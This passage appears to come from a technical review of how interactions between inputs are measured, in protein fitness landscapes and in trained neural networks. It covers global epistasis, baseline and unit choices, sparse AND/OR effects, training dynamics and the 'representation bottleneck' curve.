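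Suppose that each of three mutations alone halves fitness, that any two together reduce it to 10%, and that all three reduce it to 0.5%. The multiplicative formula predicts 0.8% for all three from the single and pairwise effects. The actual value is lower, so the three-way effect is negative. The chimeric formula predicts −10%, an impossible fitness, and the actual value is higher, so the three-way effect is positive. When Chitra and colleagues drew fitness values at random, the two formulas disagreed about the sign for 28% of triples, 43% of groups of four and 48% of groups of five. In real yeast data, switching to the multiplicative formula changed the sign of 12% of 7,957 three-gene interactions.

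### Curved scales in proteins

Researchers have studied the effect of output scale most thoroughly in proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a mutation can swap one amino acid for another. Geneticists call interactions between mutations epistasis, and global epistasis when they come from a single curved scale that affects all mutations alike. For example, each mutation in an antibody might add a fixed amount to its binding energy, while an experiment measures the share of antibody that binds. That share can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a mutation that changes the share a lot in the middle of the range changes it very little near either end.

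Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, reanalysed 20 datasets on antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and others, with between 32 and 160,000 possible variants each. They added up the effects in each variant to get a score s, then converted it into a predicted measurement y with an S-shaped curve:

y = L + (U − L)/(1 + e^(−s))

L and U are the lower and upper limits of the measurement. The table shows the median R² on variants not used for fitting.

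| Highest order included | Without the curve | With the curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With the curve, single mutations and pairs explained at least 92% of the variance in every dataset. In the most extreme case, a set of antibodies with 99.9% of variants at the lower limit, the curve raised the share of variance explained by single mutations from 1% to 97%.

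The curve has only two adjustable parameters, which limits how much of the real interactions it could absorb. Park and colleagues also tested it on simulated proteins that had only third-order effects and a curved scale. Models limited to single mutations and pairs explained none of the variance, as they should, and third-order models explained all of it.

Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) replied to an earlier version of the paper in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. They helped collect several of the datasets, and they point out that many of these already record binding energy, which should be additive without rescaling. They also simulated a protein with twelve sites, four pairwise interactions and no curved scale. When they plotted its measurements against an additive model's predictions, the points still formed a curve. Correcting for this curve as if it were a global effect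 would hide the four real interactions.

The two groups also disagree about variants with no detectable binding. In one of the antibody datasets, Park and colleagues found that a variant needed three particular mutations to bind measurably, and they described each mutation as adding a similar amount to the hidden score. Dupic and colleagues argue that mutations which do nothing separately but produce binding together are an important kind of high-order interaction. If every variant without all three mutations measures as zero, the measurements alone give little basis for choosing between a hidden sum and a true three-way effect. Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage here, because they can read the logit directly and see whether it changes before the probability does.

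### Where higher orders still matter

Dupic and colleagues also object that the share of variance is a poor measure of importance. In one antibody dataset, the model that best predicted new variants included fifth-order effects, some as large as 0.5 with an error of about 0.005. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *High-order epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories*, took measurements of every combination of five mutations and removed the high-order effects by computer. Although these effects were small, removing them strongly changed which sequences of mutations evolution was likely to follow.

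The size of the dataset may matter too. Most of the proteins that Park and colleagues studied varied at 16 sites or fewer, and they acknowledge that larger collections, with variants that fold differently, might reveal more high-order effects. Sethi and Zou's *Importance of higher-order epistasis in protein sequence-function relationships* examines ten larger datasets, some of which cover a whole protein. Sethi and Zou trained a modified "epistatic transformer" with one, two or three attention layers. Each layer at most doubles the number of sites that can interact, so the three versions are limited to orders two, four and eight. All three pass their output through a final S-shaped curve.

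Additive effects explained most of the variance in these datasets as well. Groups of three or more explained between almost none and about 60% of the variance due to interactions. They contributed most in GRB2-SH3, a small protein domain, where they explained about 15% of all the variance in the protein's abundance. The fitted curves for the order-two and order-eight models were very similar, so a better curve is unlikely to explain the improvement.

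Higher-order interactions mattered more for variants unlike the training data. In a virus shell protein, groups of three to eight sites accounted for nearly all the interaction variance among variants that were, on average, more than ten mutations away from the training data. A test on randomly chosen variants would show little of this effect because few of them are so distant.

All of these results describe proteins, but Tsui and Aghazadeh (2024), in *On Recovering Higher-order Interactions from Protein Language Models*, measured interactions in ESM2, a transformer trained to fill in missing amino acids. In most of their tests they chose ten sites in a protein, allowed one alternative amino acid at each, and ran the model on all 1,024 combinations. They calculated the average order of the Fourier terms up to order five, weighting each term by its share of the variance.

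The average order was 1.1 for the tumour protein TP53, so single mutations accounted for nearly all the variance. It was 1.8 for both green fluorescent protein and GB1, a small bacterial protein fragment. In two regions of GB1 that Tsui and Aghazadeh examined more closely, orders three and above accounted for 3% and 10% of the variance. A sparse search over all 20 amino acids at each site found no effects above order two in the same regions, although its R² was only about 0.7. Tsui and Aghazadeh suggest that the search missed higher-order terms because they are smaller. They applied the Fourier transform directly to ESM2's scores, without fitting a curve, so some of the higher-order variance could still be an effect of scale.

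### The choice of units

Merging inputs into larger units can lower the highest order but never raise it. Splitting them does the opposite, so the face detector's three-way effect could have an order in the hundreds if the units were pixels instead of patches.

Larger units can also make interactions look stronger. Two ten-word sentences give 100 pairs made of one word from each sentence. If each pair has a joint effect of 0.01, an analyst who measures interactions between words might dismiss them all as noise, while one who measures interactions between sentences would find a joint effect of 1.

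The choice of units limits comparisons between tasks. Large groups of units mattered more in HotpotQA, where the units were sentences, than in short film reviews, where they were words. Measuring HotpotQA in words would probably give even higher orders, because the effect of one sentence usually depends on several of its words.

Many studies avoid having too many inputs by selecting about ten. Zhang and colleagues used ten image patches, ten words or phrases, or nine regions of a 3D object. This caps the measured order at ten, but it can also lower the measured order of effects well below the cap. If an analyst selects the eyes and nose as units and leaves the mouth visible in every masked version, the face detector's three-way effect appears as a pairwise effect, because the analyst never tests what happens without the mouth.

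People also often define the units. For 3D models of motorbikes, which have about 2,500 points each, Li and Zhang used parts labelled by human annotators, such as the front wheel, the seat and the light. This suits a comparison with human limits, since a person would treat a wheel as one chunk, but it assumes that the network does too. If the network relies on half of the wheel and a piece of the frame, this can only appear in the analysis as an interaction between wheel and frame.

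The units can instead be learned features, which are patterns of activity inside the network. If an early layer has a feature that responds to "never fails", later layers may only add its effect to the score. The order is then two from the words to the feature and one from the feature to the output, and both numbers are needed to describe the whole computation.

### The choice of baseline

Park and colleagues give an example of how the starting point changes the measured effects. Two sites in a protein can each be in state A or B, and the protein works (v = 1) only if both are B. Starting from AA, there are no single effects and one pairwise effect of +1. Starting from BB, changing either site has an effect of −1, and the pair has an effect of +1, which corrects for counting the same loss twice. Starting from BA, changing the second site has an effect of +1, and the pair has an effect of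 −1. The squared correlation between the order-one predictions and the true values is 0 from AA, 0.67 from BB and 0.33 from BA.

In this example, refitting the single effects gives an R² of 67% from any starting point, because the same four proteins are involved each time. Refitting doesn't solve the problem in a neural network, because a different baseline produces different masked inputs, so the analyst measures a different function.

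Tsui and Aghazadeh tested a real model with 19 random choices of replacement amino acids for each set of sites in a protein. Replacing an amino acid is similar to masking it. The average interaction order varied by about 30% from its mean across these choices, even though the protein and the sites stayed the same.

A baseline can hide interactions completely. Li and Zhang used zero as the baseline for pictures of handwritten digits, in which zero is black, the background colour. Masking a background pixel therefore changes nothing, and every dividend that involves such a pixel is zero. This baseline hides any interaction that involves the gaps on the left side of a 3, even though those gaps are the main difference between a 3 and an 8.

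A baseline can also create interactions, because a heavily masked input may be unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to its score for each of ten words in a review, but gives a score of 0 when fewer than three words are present. The model is additive on any ordinary review. Yet its dividends are 0 for single words and pairs, 0.9 for each group of three, −2.4 for each group of four and 4.5 for each group of five, although the full score is only 3. These interactions come from how the model handles nearly blank text.

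OR interactions and Fourier coefficients are less vulnerable to this problem. OR interactions start from the full review, so in this example they would correctly show an effect of 0.3 for each word and none for groups of two to seven words. Fourier coefficients weight all masked versions equally, and only 5.5% of these have fewer than three words. But the typical masked version is still missing half its words, which also makes it unusual text.

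The usual baseline depends on the type of data. Li and Zhang used zero for digits, the average value for tables and photographs, and the centre of the object for 3D points, which moves all the masked points to the same place. For text, Zhang and colleagues describe using a padding token or a particular list of numbers instead of a mask token. None of these baselines makes an input absent in the way that a player can be absent from the economists' games.

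Li and Zhang mention that another paper from their group used the interactions to define the best baseline values. This could reduce artificial effects like those in the ten-word example. But if researchers choose a baseline because it makes interactions few or simple, they can't treat that result as independent evidence about the network.

### What stable interactions can show

Researchers who use these methods reply that the interactions recur too reliably to be arbitrary artefacts. Zhang and colleagues studied a network that recognises eyeglasses in photographs, using nine parts of the face as units. They listed the 100 interactions that were most often large across 50 faces. On average, this list covered 83.0% of the large interactions in a face. A similar list for 100 motorbikes covered 68.7%. With nine units there are about 1,000 possible AND and OR terms, so a random list of 100 would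 cover about 10%. They also found that many interactions recur in different language models.

This is good evidence that the interactions are not noise, but weaker evidence about their order, because the researchers used the same kind of units, baseline and output scale for every face. A distortion from any of these would tend to recur too. In the doubling example, the five-way dividend would be 1 for every input on which the five factors double the score, and in every network that had learned the same rule, but it would still disappear on a log scale.

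A better test is to vary these choices and see which interactions remain. For text, one could replace words with natural alternatives as well as with mask tokens, as researchers did with "trolley" and "tram". For images, one could replace a region with a grey patch and then with a patch from another photograph. An effect that keeps its order under both kinds of replacement is unlikely to come from the network's response to strange inputs. Reporting results for two unit sizes, and stating what happened to the unselected parts of the input, would show how much the order depends on how the input was divided.

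For output scale, the natural comparison is an additive score followed by a simple curve. Researchers don't always include additive comparisons. preLights, a site that discusses new biology papers, highlights a critique of MULTI-evolve, a method said to learn interactions between mutations. The original work had not compared the method's predictions with a simple additive model's, so it did not show whether the method had learned any interactions. Dupic and colleagues recommend four checks before adopting a curve: whether the output should be additive, whether the measurements fall within the detectable range, whether a few specific interactions could explain the bend, and whether the curve makes the description shorter.

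Repeating the measurement is also worthwhile, even with the same data and settings. *ORBIT-FMIB* (Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to estimate how much information ESM-2's layers carry about interactions of each order in GB1. In the first run, the last layer kept 97% of the peak amount for orders one and two but only 86% for orders three and four, which looked like a selective loss of higher-order information. Retraining all 1,395 small networks with the same code, data and random seeds reduced the gap from 11 percentage points to less than 2. When the test data were paired in another equally reasonable way, the higher orders kept slightly more than the lower orders.

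## Which orders trained networks encode, and when they learn them

Much of the evidence on which orders trained networks use comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which by 2024 had written more than 30 papers on interactions. The group's central finding is that a network's score for an input depends on a few dozen AND and OR effects. In well-trained networks, most of the strength of these effects is at low orders. High-order effects appear mainly when a network overfits, meaning it learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't help with new ones.

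### A few dozen effects per input

Zhang and colleagues tested four image classifiers (VGG-16 and three ResNets) on 1,000 photographs, and PointNet, which classifies 3D objects, on 100 motorbikes. They also tested language models on 100 sentences about topics such as monetary policy and public health. The language models were five versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, several DeepSeek-R1 distillations (smaller models trained on R1's outputs), and Phi-4 (14 billion parameters). The score was the log odds of the correct category for the classifiers and of the next token for the language models.

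Each input had only nine or ten units, so the researchers could run every masked version. For photographs, they masked parts of the feature map that an early layer computes, not the pixels. They divided this map into 25 blocks, used the ten with the highest average activation as units, and left the other 15 visible throughout. For text, they picked meaningful phrases by hand. Masking the feature map can lower the measured order, as merging inputs does, because anything the early layers have combined within a block doesn't count as an interaction.

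After fitting AND and OR terms together, the researchers called a term salient if it was larger than 2% of the average difference between a model's outputs on the full and fully masked inputs. Models averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient terms per input, out of 2,048 possible terms (1,024 for PointNet). The number didn't change much with model size. The 100 largest terms and a constant reproduced the outputs on masked inputs with an R² of about 0.997.

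If the 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers, the 100 largest Fourier terms would explain only about 43% of their variation, so the networks' outputs are far more regular than chance. But the high R² is little evidence about order, because ten units form only 55 singles and pairs, and a description with 100 terms has room for all of them. Refitting the description without the effects above order four would be a better test.

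### Why only a few effects can be large

Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for this sparsity. Let u(k) be the average score when k of the n units are visible, on a scale where the fully masked input scores 0 and the full input scores at most 1. The argument assumes that u(k) rises as more units become visible, and that it does so smoothly. Smoothness means that the gain from one more visible unit changes little from one step to the next:

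|u(k+2) − 2u(k+1) + u(k)| ≤ c/n

where c is a constant. Individual masked versions can break both rules, because only the averages matter.

These averages restrict the total effect at each order. A group of j units is complete in a fraction C(k, j)/C(n, j) of the masked versions that have k visible units. With AND effects alone, therefore:

u(k) = Σ A(j) × C(k, j)/C(n, j), over j from 1 to k

Here A(j) is the sum of all effects of order j, so the n averages determine the n sums. For example, if u rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps, A(1) is 1 and every other sum is 0. OR effects add another n sums, and the researchers look for the smallest sums that fit the averages. They generated 10,000 random curves for each combination of settings and found that these sums were small for at least 95% of them, but they didn't prove that the sums are small for every smooth curve.

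Using the sums to bound the number of large effects requires an assumption about how much the effects cancel. Effects of the same order can have opposite signs, so their sum may be small even if each effect is large. Let η be the total size of the sums divided by the total size of the individual effects. If the sums total M in size, the individual effects total M/η, and at most M/(ηε) of them can be larger than a threshold ε.

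For the curve with equal steps, M is 1. With a threshold of 0.02, there can be at most 133 salient effects at the average η the researchers measured in language models (0.376), and at most 202 at the average for image networks (0.247). If η were 0.01, the limit would be 5,000, more than the number of possible terms, so it would have no effect.

The researchers measured η rather than deriving it from their two conditions, and report that it was above 0.1 for over 96.6% of inputs to language models and over 86.9% of inputs to image networks. However, measuring η requires extracting all the effects first, after which the large ones can simply be counted. The argument is therefore more useful for explaining why sparsity is common than for predicting it in a new network.

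An earlier version by Ren and colleagues assumed that the average score doesn't fall too steeply when units are masked. In three language models, they found that the score with half the words visible averaged at least about 35% of the full score. The average score rose steadily with the number of visible words for 85% to 90% of the sentences. The remaining sentences also had few salient effects, between 43 and 80 on average, so sparsity doesn't require this condition. The table compares the average number of salient effects with the average limit from the proof. Ten words form 1,024 groups.

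| Network | Salient effects | Limit from the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 184 |
| Small network for TV news data | 54 | 229 |

Sparse interactions can still be high-order. Ren and colleagues assumed a maximum order, but in this comparison they set it at nine, which for ten words rules out only the effect of all ten together. Nothing else in either argument makes small groups more likely. Fifty five-way effects would count as sparse, but a person couldn't take in even one of them at once. The ten-item checklist is sparser still, with a single effect of order ten, although its average score jumps from 0 to 1 at the last check and so isn't smooth.

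Zhou and colleagues found that small image and tabular networks had more salient effects at middle orders than at low or high ones. Part of the reason is simply that ten units form 252 groups of five but only ten groups of one. Many weak five-way effects can outnumber a few strong single effects without mattering more. (The group's separate finding about pairwise effects in contexts of different sizes measures something else.)

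### Which effects different networks share

Low-order interactions are stronger than high-order ones in trained language models. Ren and colleagues found that high-order effects in the same three models were usually close to zero. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models and found too few effects of orders eight to ten to draw firm conclusions about them.

Different models are also most likely to share low-order effects. Zhang and colleagues used the same prompts to compare Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek distillation built on Llama, and Phi-4 with a distillation built on Qwen. They counted an effect as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. In both comparisons, the overlap was greatest for effects involving single units and pairs of units.

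Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, extended the comparison to 15 models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on financial texts and Wikipedia articles. They typically found 50 to 150 interactions per prompt. One interaction, between "strong" and "spatial", added 0.87 to the score for "variation" as the next word. The effects that models shared were mostly positive and low-order, and accounted for most of a model's score. More advanced models shared more of them. Effects found in only one model were more often high-order, and their positive and negative contributions largely cancelled out, so Lou and colleagues compare them to noise.

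However, cancellation is weak evidence of noise. The hall lamp follows a simple rule, but its dividends also cancel exactly when all four switches are up. Effects that cancel on the full input can still change the score greatly when some units are masked.

A comparison with random groups is more convincing. Li and Zhang trained pairs of smaller networks on the same task and found that 50% to 95% of one network's salient effects were also salient in the other, with the strongest effects recurring most often. For random sets of groups of the same size, the overlap was usually below 5%. They didn't make this comparison separately for each order, although chance agreement is much more likely among ten single units than among hundreds of larger groups.

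### How much carries over to new data

To test whether effects generalise, Zhang and colleagues used a method from He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*. They trained one VGG-16 network on each half of the training images from Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. An effect in the first network counted as generalisable if the second network also had it, with the same sign. Generalisable effects accounted for more than 70% of the strength of first-order effects but only 32.75% of the strength of sixth-order effects. Across all orders, they accounted for 42.7% of the strength of positive effects and 31.6% of the strength of negative effects.

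A third is well above chance. Ten units allow 420 AND and OR terms of order six. Even if this network had 79 salient terms, the highest average in the main experiment, and all of them were of order six, two unrelated networks would share fewer than 10%. Two networks trained on different photographs therefore shared some joint effects of six blocks, which is more than people can handle at once. This is evidence that image networks learn some genuine effects of this size, although the researchers used the same kind of blocks, baseline and output scale for both networks.

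High-order effects may carry over less well because they are more sensitive to small changes in the input. When Zhou and colleagues added random noise to inputs, the variance of an effect grew roughly exponentially with its order. When they made small changes designed to mislead the network, high-order effects were more likely to switch between supporting and opposing the correct answer.

The orders a network learns also depend on what the task requires. Li and Zhang recoloured a set of pictures so that every bird was blue and every background red. Networks trained to tell birds from backgrounds then relied little on joint effects of several patches, because colour was enough.

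### How the orders change during training

Before training, a network's parameters are random and its interactions are mostly of middle order. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) first described how training changes these interactions in two phases. In the early phase, middle- and high-order effects shrink and low-order effects become dominant. In the later phase, the network learns effects of gradually increasing order. The later phase begins at about the time the gap between training loss and test loss starts to widen. The loss measures how wrong a network's answers are, and a widening gap is the usual sign of overfitting.

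*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* reports the same pattern in image networks, the language model BERT and a network for 3D shapes, with training data ranging from handwritten digits to film reviews. Zhang and colleagues also saw it in a VGG-16 network trained for 256 passes through Tiny-ImageNet. After eight passes, most of the interaction strength was in single units and pairs. Strengths are measured relative to the average across orders at each stage, so high orders can appear to shrink just because low orders are growing.

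Noise alone can produce middle-order effects like those at the start of training, so they aren't evidence that an untrained network combines five patches in any useful way. There are more groups of middle size, and the dividend of a larger group sums more outputs and so accumulates more noise. If the masked outputs for ten units were independent random numbers, the total strength of the six-way dividends would be about 119 times that of the single-unit dividends, before any search for a sparse description.

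Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, use this difference in shape to separate the two kinds of effect. They model generalisable effects as fading with order and the rest as peaking at middle orders, in proportion to the number of possible groups. To test this, they added random noise to the parameters of well-trained networks. The new effects peaked at middle orders and became stronger with more noise, while the estimated generalisable part hardly changed. As they acknowledge, the model describes only a general trend, so it can't show whether a particular five-way effect is noise.

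### Why the orders climb again

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* explains the climb by treating training as a gradual reduction of noise in the network's parameters. It assumes that the noise in whether an AND effect switches on has a variance of 2^k × s, where k is the order and s is the noise level. The network does best by shrinking effects that are too noisy to rely on. For a single AND effect fitted by itself, minimising the squared error over all masked versions gives:

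learned size = final size/(1 + 4^k × s)

With the noise s at 0.01, a single-unit effect reaches 96% of its final size, a three-way effect 61% and a five-way effect only 9%. If s falls to 0.0001, the five-way effect reaches 91%. The network therefore learns low-order effects first and high-order effects later, as the noise falls. The initial loss of middle orders instead occurs because training removes the random effects the network started with.

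The theory's predictions matched the measured strengths closely, but the researchers took the final effects from the trained network and chose the noise level that gave the best match at each stage. They also assumed that the noise in different effects was independent. The match shows that a single falling noise level can describe the order in which effects appear, but not that falling noise causes that order.

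He and colleagues divide training into three phases instead of two, and increasingly complex effects appear in the second and third. They say that learning non-generalisable effects directly causes the gap between training and test loss. This is partly true by definition, because the effects add up to the network's output, so any difference in loss must appear in them. The finding that the responsible effects tend to be of high order is more informative.

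Zhou and colleagues found better evidence of a link between high-order effects and overfitting when they deliberately mislabelled up to 30% of the training images. A network can learn a wrong label only by memorising something about the mislabelled image. The network's high-order effects grew stronger as the number of wrong labels increased.

But high order isn't always a sign of overfitting. Zhou and colleagues also trained a small network on a rule consisting of one AND effect among ten on-off inputs. When the effect was low-order, the network learned it directly. When it was high-order, the network first learned a mixture of low-order effects, then moved to higher orders and gradually dropped the early ones. The orders climbed in the second case because the correct rule was high-order. A climb during ordinary training could also include some real high-order patterns, as the agreement at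 order six suggests.

### Which inputs acquire high-order effects

Averages over many inputs can hide large differences between them. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, found that as networks began to overfit, high-order, mutually cancelling effects appeared on only some inputs, which they call "confusing samples". On the other inputs, the effects remained mostly low-order.

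Confusing samples are not quite the same as hard samples, which are those with the highest loss during training. Most hard samples had many high-order effects that cancelled out, which left the network with low confidence, but some were hard because they had few effects of any kind. The network classified some confusing samples with high confidence because they also had many low-order effects that supported the right answer.

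Image networks with similar accuracy had very different sets of confusing samples, even when they shared a design and differed only in their random starting parameters. This suggests that the confusing samples aren't simply the unusual or ambiguous ones, which would probably be much the same for every network.

To find the cause, the researchers varied one part of the network at a time. Two networks with the same design, training data and starting values in the upper layers, but different lower layers, had different confusing samples. When two networks had the same lower layers, their confusing samples were similar even though they were trained on separate sets of 1,000 images. Sharing only the first layer was enough to produce this similarity. Changing the upper layers or the overall design had much less effect on which samples were confusing. The results were similar for a small BERT model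 trained on film reviews.

This complicates the test of which effects generalise. Two networks may disagree about a six-way effect because their first layers differ rather than because one has overfitted. A useful control would be to train two networks on the same images from different starting values and measure how much they disagree at each order.

A network may encode mostly low-order interactions on average and still depend on large joint effects for a minority of inputs, which affects whether people can follow what it does. That minority differs from one network to the next, so studying one network wouldn't reveal which inputs depend on large joint effects in another.

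### Fine-tuning and larger models

Most of the training experiments used small networks, but the same pattern appears when developers fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked interactions in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one interaction, the words "laws", "of" and "motion" in a physics prompt together added 0.41 to the score for "acceleration".

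Fine-tuning removed many of the models' effects within roughly the first 1,000 training steps. The removed effects tended to be of high order, and about half were positive and half negative, while the surviving ones were mostly positive and low-order. After that, high-order cancelling effects gradually returned as the gap between training and test loss widened. The models learned few reliable new effects at any stage, which the researchers take as a reason to stop fine-tuning early. But they judged reliability partly by whether a different language model had the same effect. By that standard, anything new a model learned from specialised examples would look unreliable if the comparison model hadn't learned it too.

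The largest models in any of these experiments have 14 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. The number of salient effects stays steady from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which makes a sudden change in larger models less likely but doesn't rule one out. Outside researchers can't repeat these measurements in the same way on closed models, because masking a word by replacing its internal representation requires access to the model's parameters.

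Quanshi Zhang co-authored all of the group's studies, which share most of their methods, including the small number of units and the search for sparse AND and OR terms. Independent results obtained with other methods are therefore particularly valuable. Kang and colleagues, who work separately from Zhang's group, also found almost entirely low orders in short film reviews, but low orders were less dominant in HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several passages. Predicting the next word of a sentence or naming the object in a photograph may require fewer large joint effects than answering such questions.

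## The U-shaped curve of pairwise effects by context size

Quanshi Zhang's group has also reported that networks learn simple and complex interactions but learn those in between poorly. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, called this a "representation bottleneck" and a difference between networks and people. Each interaction is between two image patches, and its complexity is the context size, the number of other patches visible. The finding therefore doesn't show that networks learn joint effects of hundreds of patches, which would clearly exceed the human limit.

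### How the researchers measured the curve

Let Δ(S) be the joint effect of inputs i and j, from the usual four-value calculation, when the other inputs in S stay visible. The pair effect at context size m is then:

I(m) = average of Δ(S), over every S with exactly m members

With n inputs, the context size m runs from 0 to n − 2. The pair effect of 7 for "never" and "fails" was at context size four, the largest possible in a six-word sentence. To measure the strength at each size, Deng and colleagues took the absolute value of I(m), averaged it over pairs and images, and divided by the mean across sizes.

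They split each image into 16 × 16 patches, replaced masked patches with the average pixel value, and used the log odds of the correct category as the score. They couldn't run every context, so they sampled 50 images, 200 pairs of nearby patches per image, and 100 random contexts for each pair at each of 13 sizes.

The strengths form a U when plotted against context size. They are high when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the patches are visible, and low when about half are visible. The researchers found this in AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets, and also in small networks for tabular data with 10 or 12 inputs, where the right side of the U was higher than for images. In December 2025, Deng and colleagues extended the tests to five vision transformers, five networks for 3D point clouds and four language models, including BERT, with the same result. The U was present by the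 tenth pass through the training data and lasted until the end of training.

### Training networks to change the curve

The researchers also designed two additions to the training loss that strengthen or weaken pair effects in a chosen range of context sizes. Both take a small set of visible patches, S₁, and a larger set that contains it, S₂, and compute:

v(S₂) − (|S₂|/|S₁|) × v(S₁)

If each patch adds its own amount to the score, this difference averages to a constant that doesn't depend on the visible patches. Anything beyond that constant must come from joint effects. One loss trains the network to classify images from the difference alone. The other makes the difference useless for classification by pushing the resulting probabilities as close to equal as possible.

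The table shows results for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 images, and for a five-layer network on census data when inputs were altered to mislead it. The loss gap is the test loss minus the training loss. A dash means the researchers gave no figure.

| Context sizes favoured | Image accuracy | Training loss | Loss gap | Census accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 86.97% | 0.093 | 0.384 | 42.40% |
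| Middle | 86.65% | – | – | 15.93% |
| Large | 88.68% | 0.004 | 0.761 | 7.31% |
| No preference (normal training) | 88.52% | 0.004 | 0.580 | 38.22% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that effects in small contexts help a network generalise and resist attacks, while effects in large contexts help it fit the training data. The results on attacks are striking, and an eight-layer network gave similar results. The evidence on fitting is weaker. Networks that favoured large contexts fitted CIFAR-10 no better than normal ones, and fitted the Tiny-ImageNet photographs slightly worse. The loss gap was smaller for small contexts, but one would expect that from almost any restriction that makes the training data harder to fit. Accuracy didn't reliably improve either. It fell for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 but rose from 56.00% to 58.68% on Tiny-ImageNet.

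Networks that favoured large contexts relied more on the layout of an object. They did much better when the visible patches formed one central block than when the same number were scattered at random. Networks that favoured small contexts gained little from the central block, and on Tiny-ImageNet they did better with scattered patches, perhaps because neighbouring patches repeat the same information.

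The network trained to favour middle-sized contexts lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The weak pairwise effects in the middle of the U therefore don't reflect a limit on what these networks can learn.

### The proof

Deng and colleagues explain the U by asking how strongly training acts on the pair effect at each context size. They start from an exact formula for the score on the full input:

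v(N) = v(∅) + Σ [v(i) − v(∅)] + Σ w(m) × I(m)

w(m) = (n − 1 − m)/[n(n − 1)]

The first sum covers single inputs. The second covers every context size and every pair, counting each pair once in each direction.

Training adjusts the parameters according to the gradient of this score, which shows how a small change in each parameter would alter it. Because the score is a sum, its gradient is too, and each pair effect contributes one part. That part is itself an average over all C(n−2, m) contexts of size m. The proof assumes that the gradients for different contexts have a mean of zero, have the same variance and are independent. An average of K such gradients is typically 1/√K as large as a single one, so the learning strength at context size m is proportional to:

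w(m)/√C(n−2, m)

With 12 inputs, each pair has one context of size 0, 252 of size 5, and one of size 10. The predicted strength at size 5 is 3.4% of the strength at size 0, and at size 10 it is 9%.

With 256 patches, the prediction is far too extreme. The predicted strength at half the patches is about 10⁻³⁸ of its value at size 0, and at the right-hand end it is only 0.4% of that value, so the curve is an L rather than a U. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*, calculating that with 100 or more inputs a network should learn almost nothing except in the smallest contexts. Deng and colleagues match the measured curves well by replacing n with a much smaller number, because they argue that a network's internal representation is redundant. But the theory doesn't determine that number, so the match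 is only modest support.

The assumption of independence is more likely to be the problem, because two contexts that differ by a single patch will usually have similar gradients. If the gradients for any two contexts have a correlation of ρ, averaging can't reduce their typical size below √ρ times that of a single gradient. A correlation of only 0.04 would keep the middle of the curve at or above 20% of its unaveraged strength, however many contexts there were.

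Deng and colleagues did check the other two assumptions in one layer of a ResNet. The gradients averaged close to zero, but their spread grew with context size. After 40 passes through the data, the standard deviation along the main direction was 0.40 with 5% of the patches visible, 0.87 with half and 1.55 with 95%. The researchers consider these differences negligible compared with the effect of the number of contexts. Still, the gradient in any single context is about twice as strong with half the patches visible as with 5%. It becomes weak only when averaged over contexts, because gradients in opposite directions cancel.

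### What a pair effect contains

A pair effect at a large context size is easy to mistake for a joint effect of many inputs. Harsanyi dividends show the difference. With the inputs in S visible, the joint effect of i and j is the sum of the dividends of every group that contains both and is otherwise inside S. A set T with t members lies inside a fraction C(m, t)/C(n−2, t) of the contexts of size m. Averaging over those contexts therefore gives:

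I(m) = Σ [C(m, t)/C(n−2, t)] × D(T with i and j), over every T that excludes i and j

In *Technical Note*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), from the same group, give an equivalent formula but reverse the two numbers in C(m, t). They call the pair effect a "mixture" of orders and propose a purified version that keeps only groups of one size. The later papers on the bottleneck use the mixture.

If a network has only single and pairwise effects, the only term left is the pair's own dividend, which has a weight of 1 at every context size, so the curve is flat. A strong pair effect with 250 other patches visible is therefore not evidence of a joint effect of 252 patches.

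The curve equals the pair's dividend at m = 0 and the negative of the pair's OR interaction at m = n − 2. A network with strong effects at both ends therefore has strong second-order terms in both the dividend and OR bases.

Larger groups of patches add to the curve mostly at large context sizes. With 256 patches, half of a three-way dividend counts at the middle context size, but only 0.35% of a ten-way dividend does. High-order AND effects could therefore raise the right side of the U, but so could three-way effects, whose contribution to I(m) changes linearly with m.

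Three-way effects can even produce the whole U. For example, a score that depends only on the share x of patches that are visible, and equals 3x² − 2x³, has no effects above order three. The first tenth of the patches adds about 0.03, the middle tenth about 0.15 and the last tenth about 0.03. As x grows, the pair effects fall in a straight line from positive to negative, crossing zero at the middle, so their absolute values form a symmetric V.

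That example also weakens the contrast with people. Deng and colleagues suggest that people learn little from a few scattered patches, a lot from a moderate number, and little more once most of the picture is visible. They report no experiment on this, but the score above behaves this way and still has a V-shaped curve. Pair effects measure how a patch's contribution changes, not how large it is. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proves that a patch's average pair effect at size m is the change in its average contribution when the context grows from m to m + 1. If contributions peak at the middle, they are hardly changing there and the average pair effect is close to zero, so a person could show the same "bottleneck".

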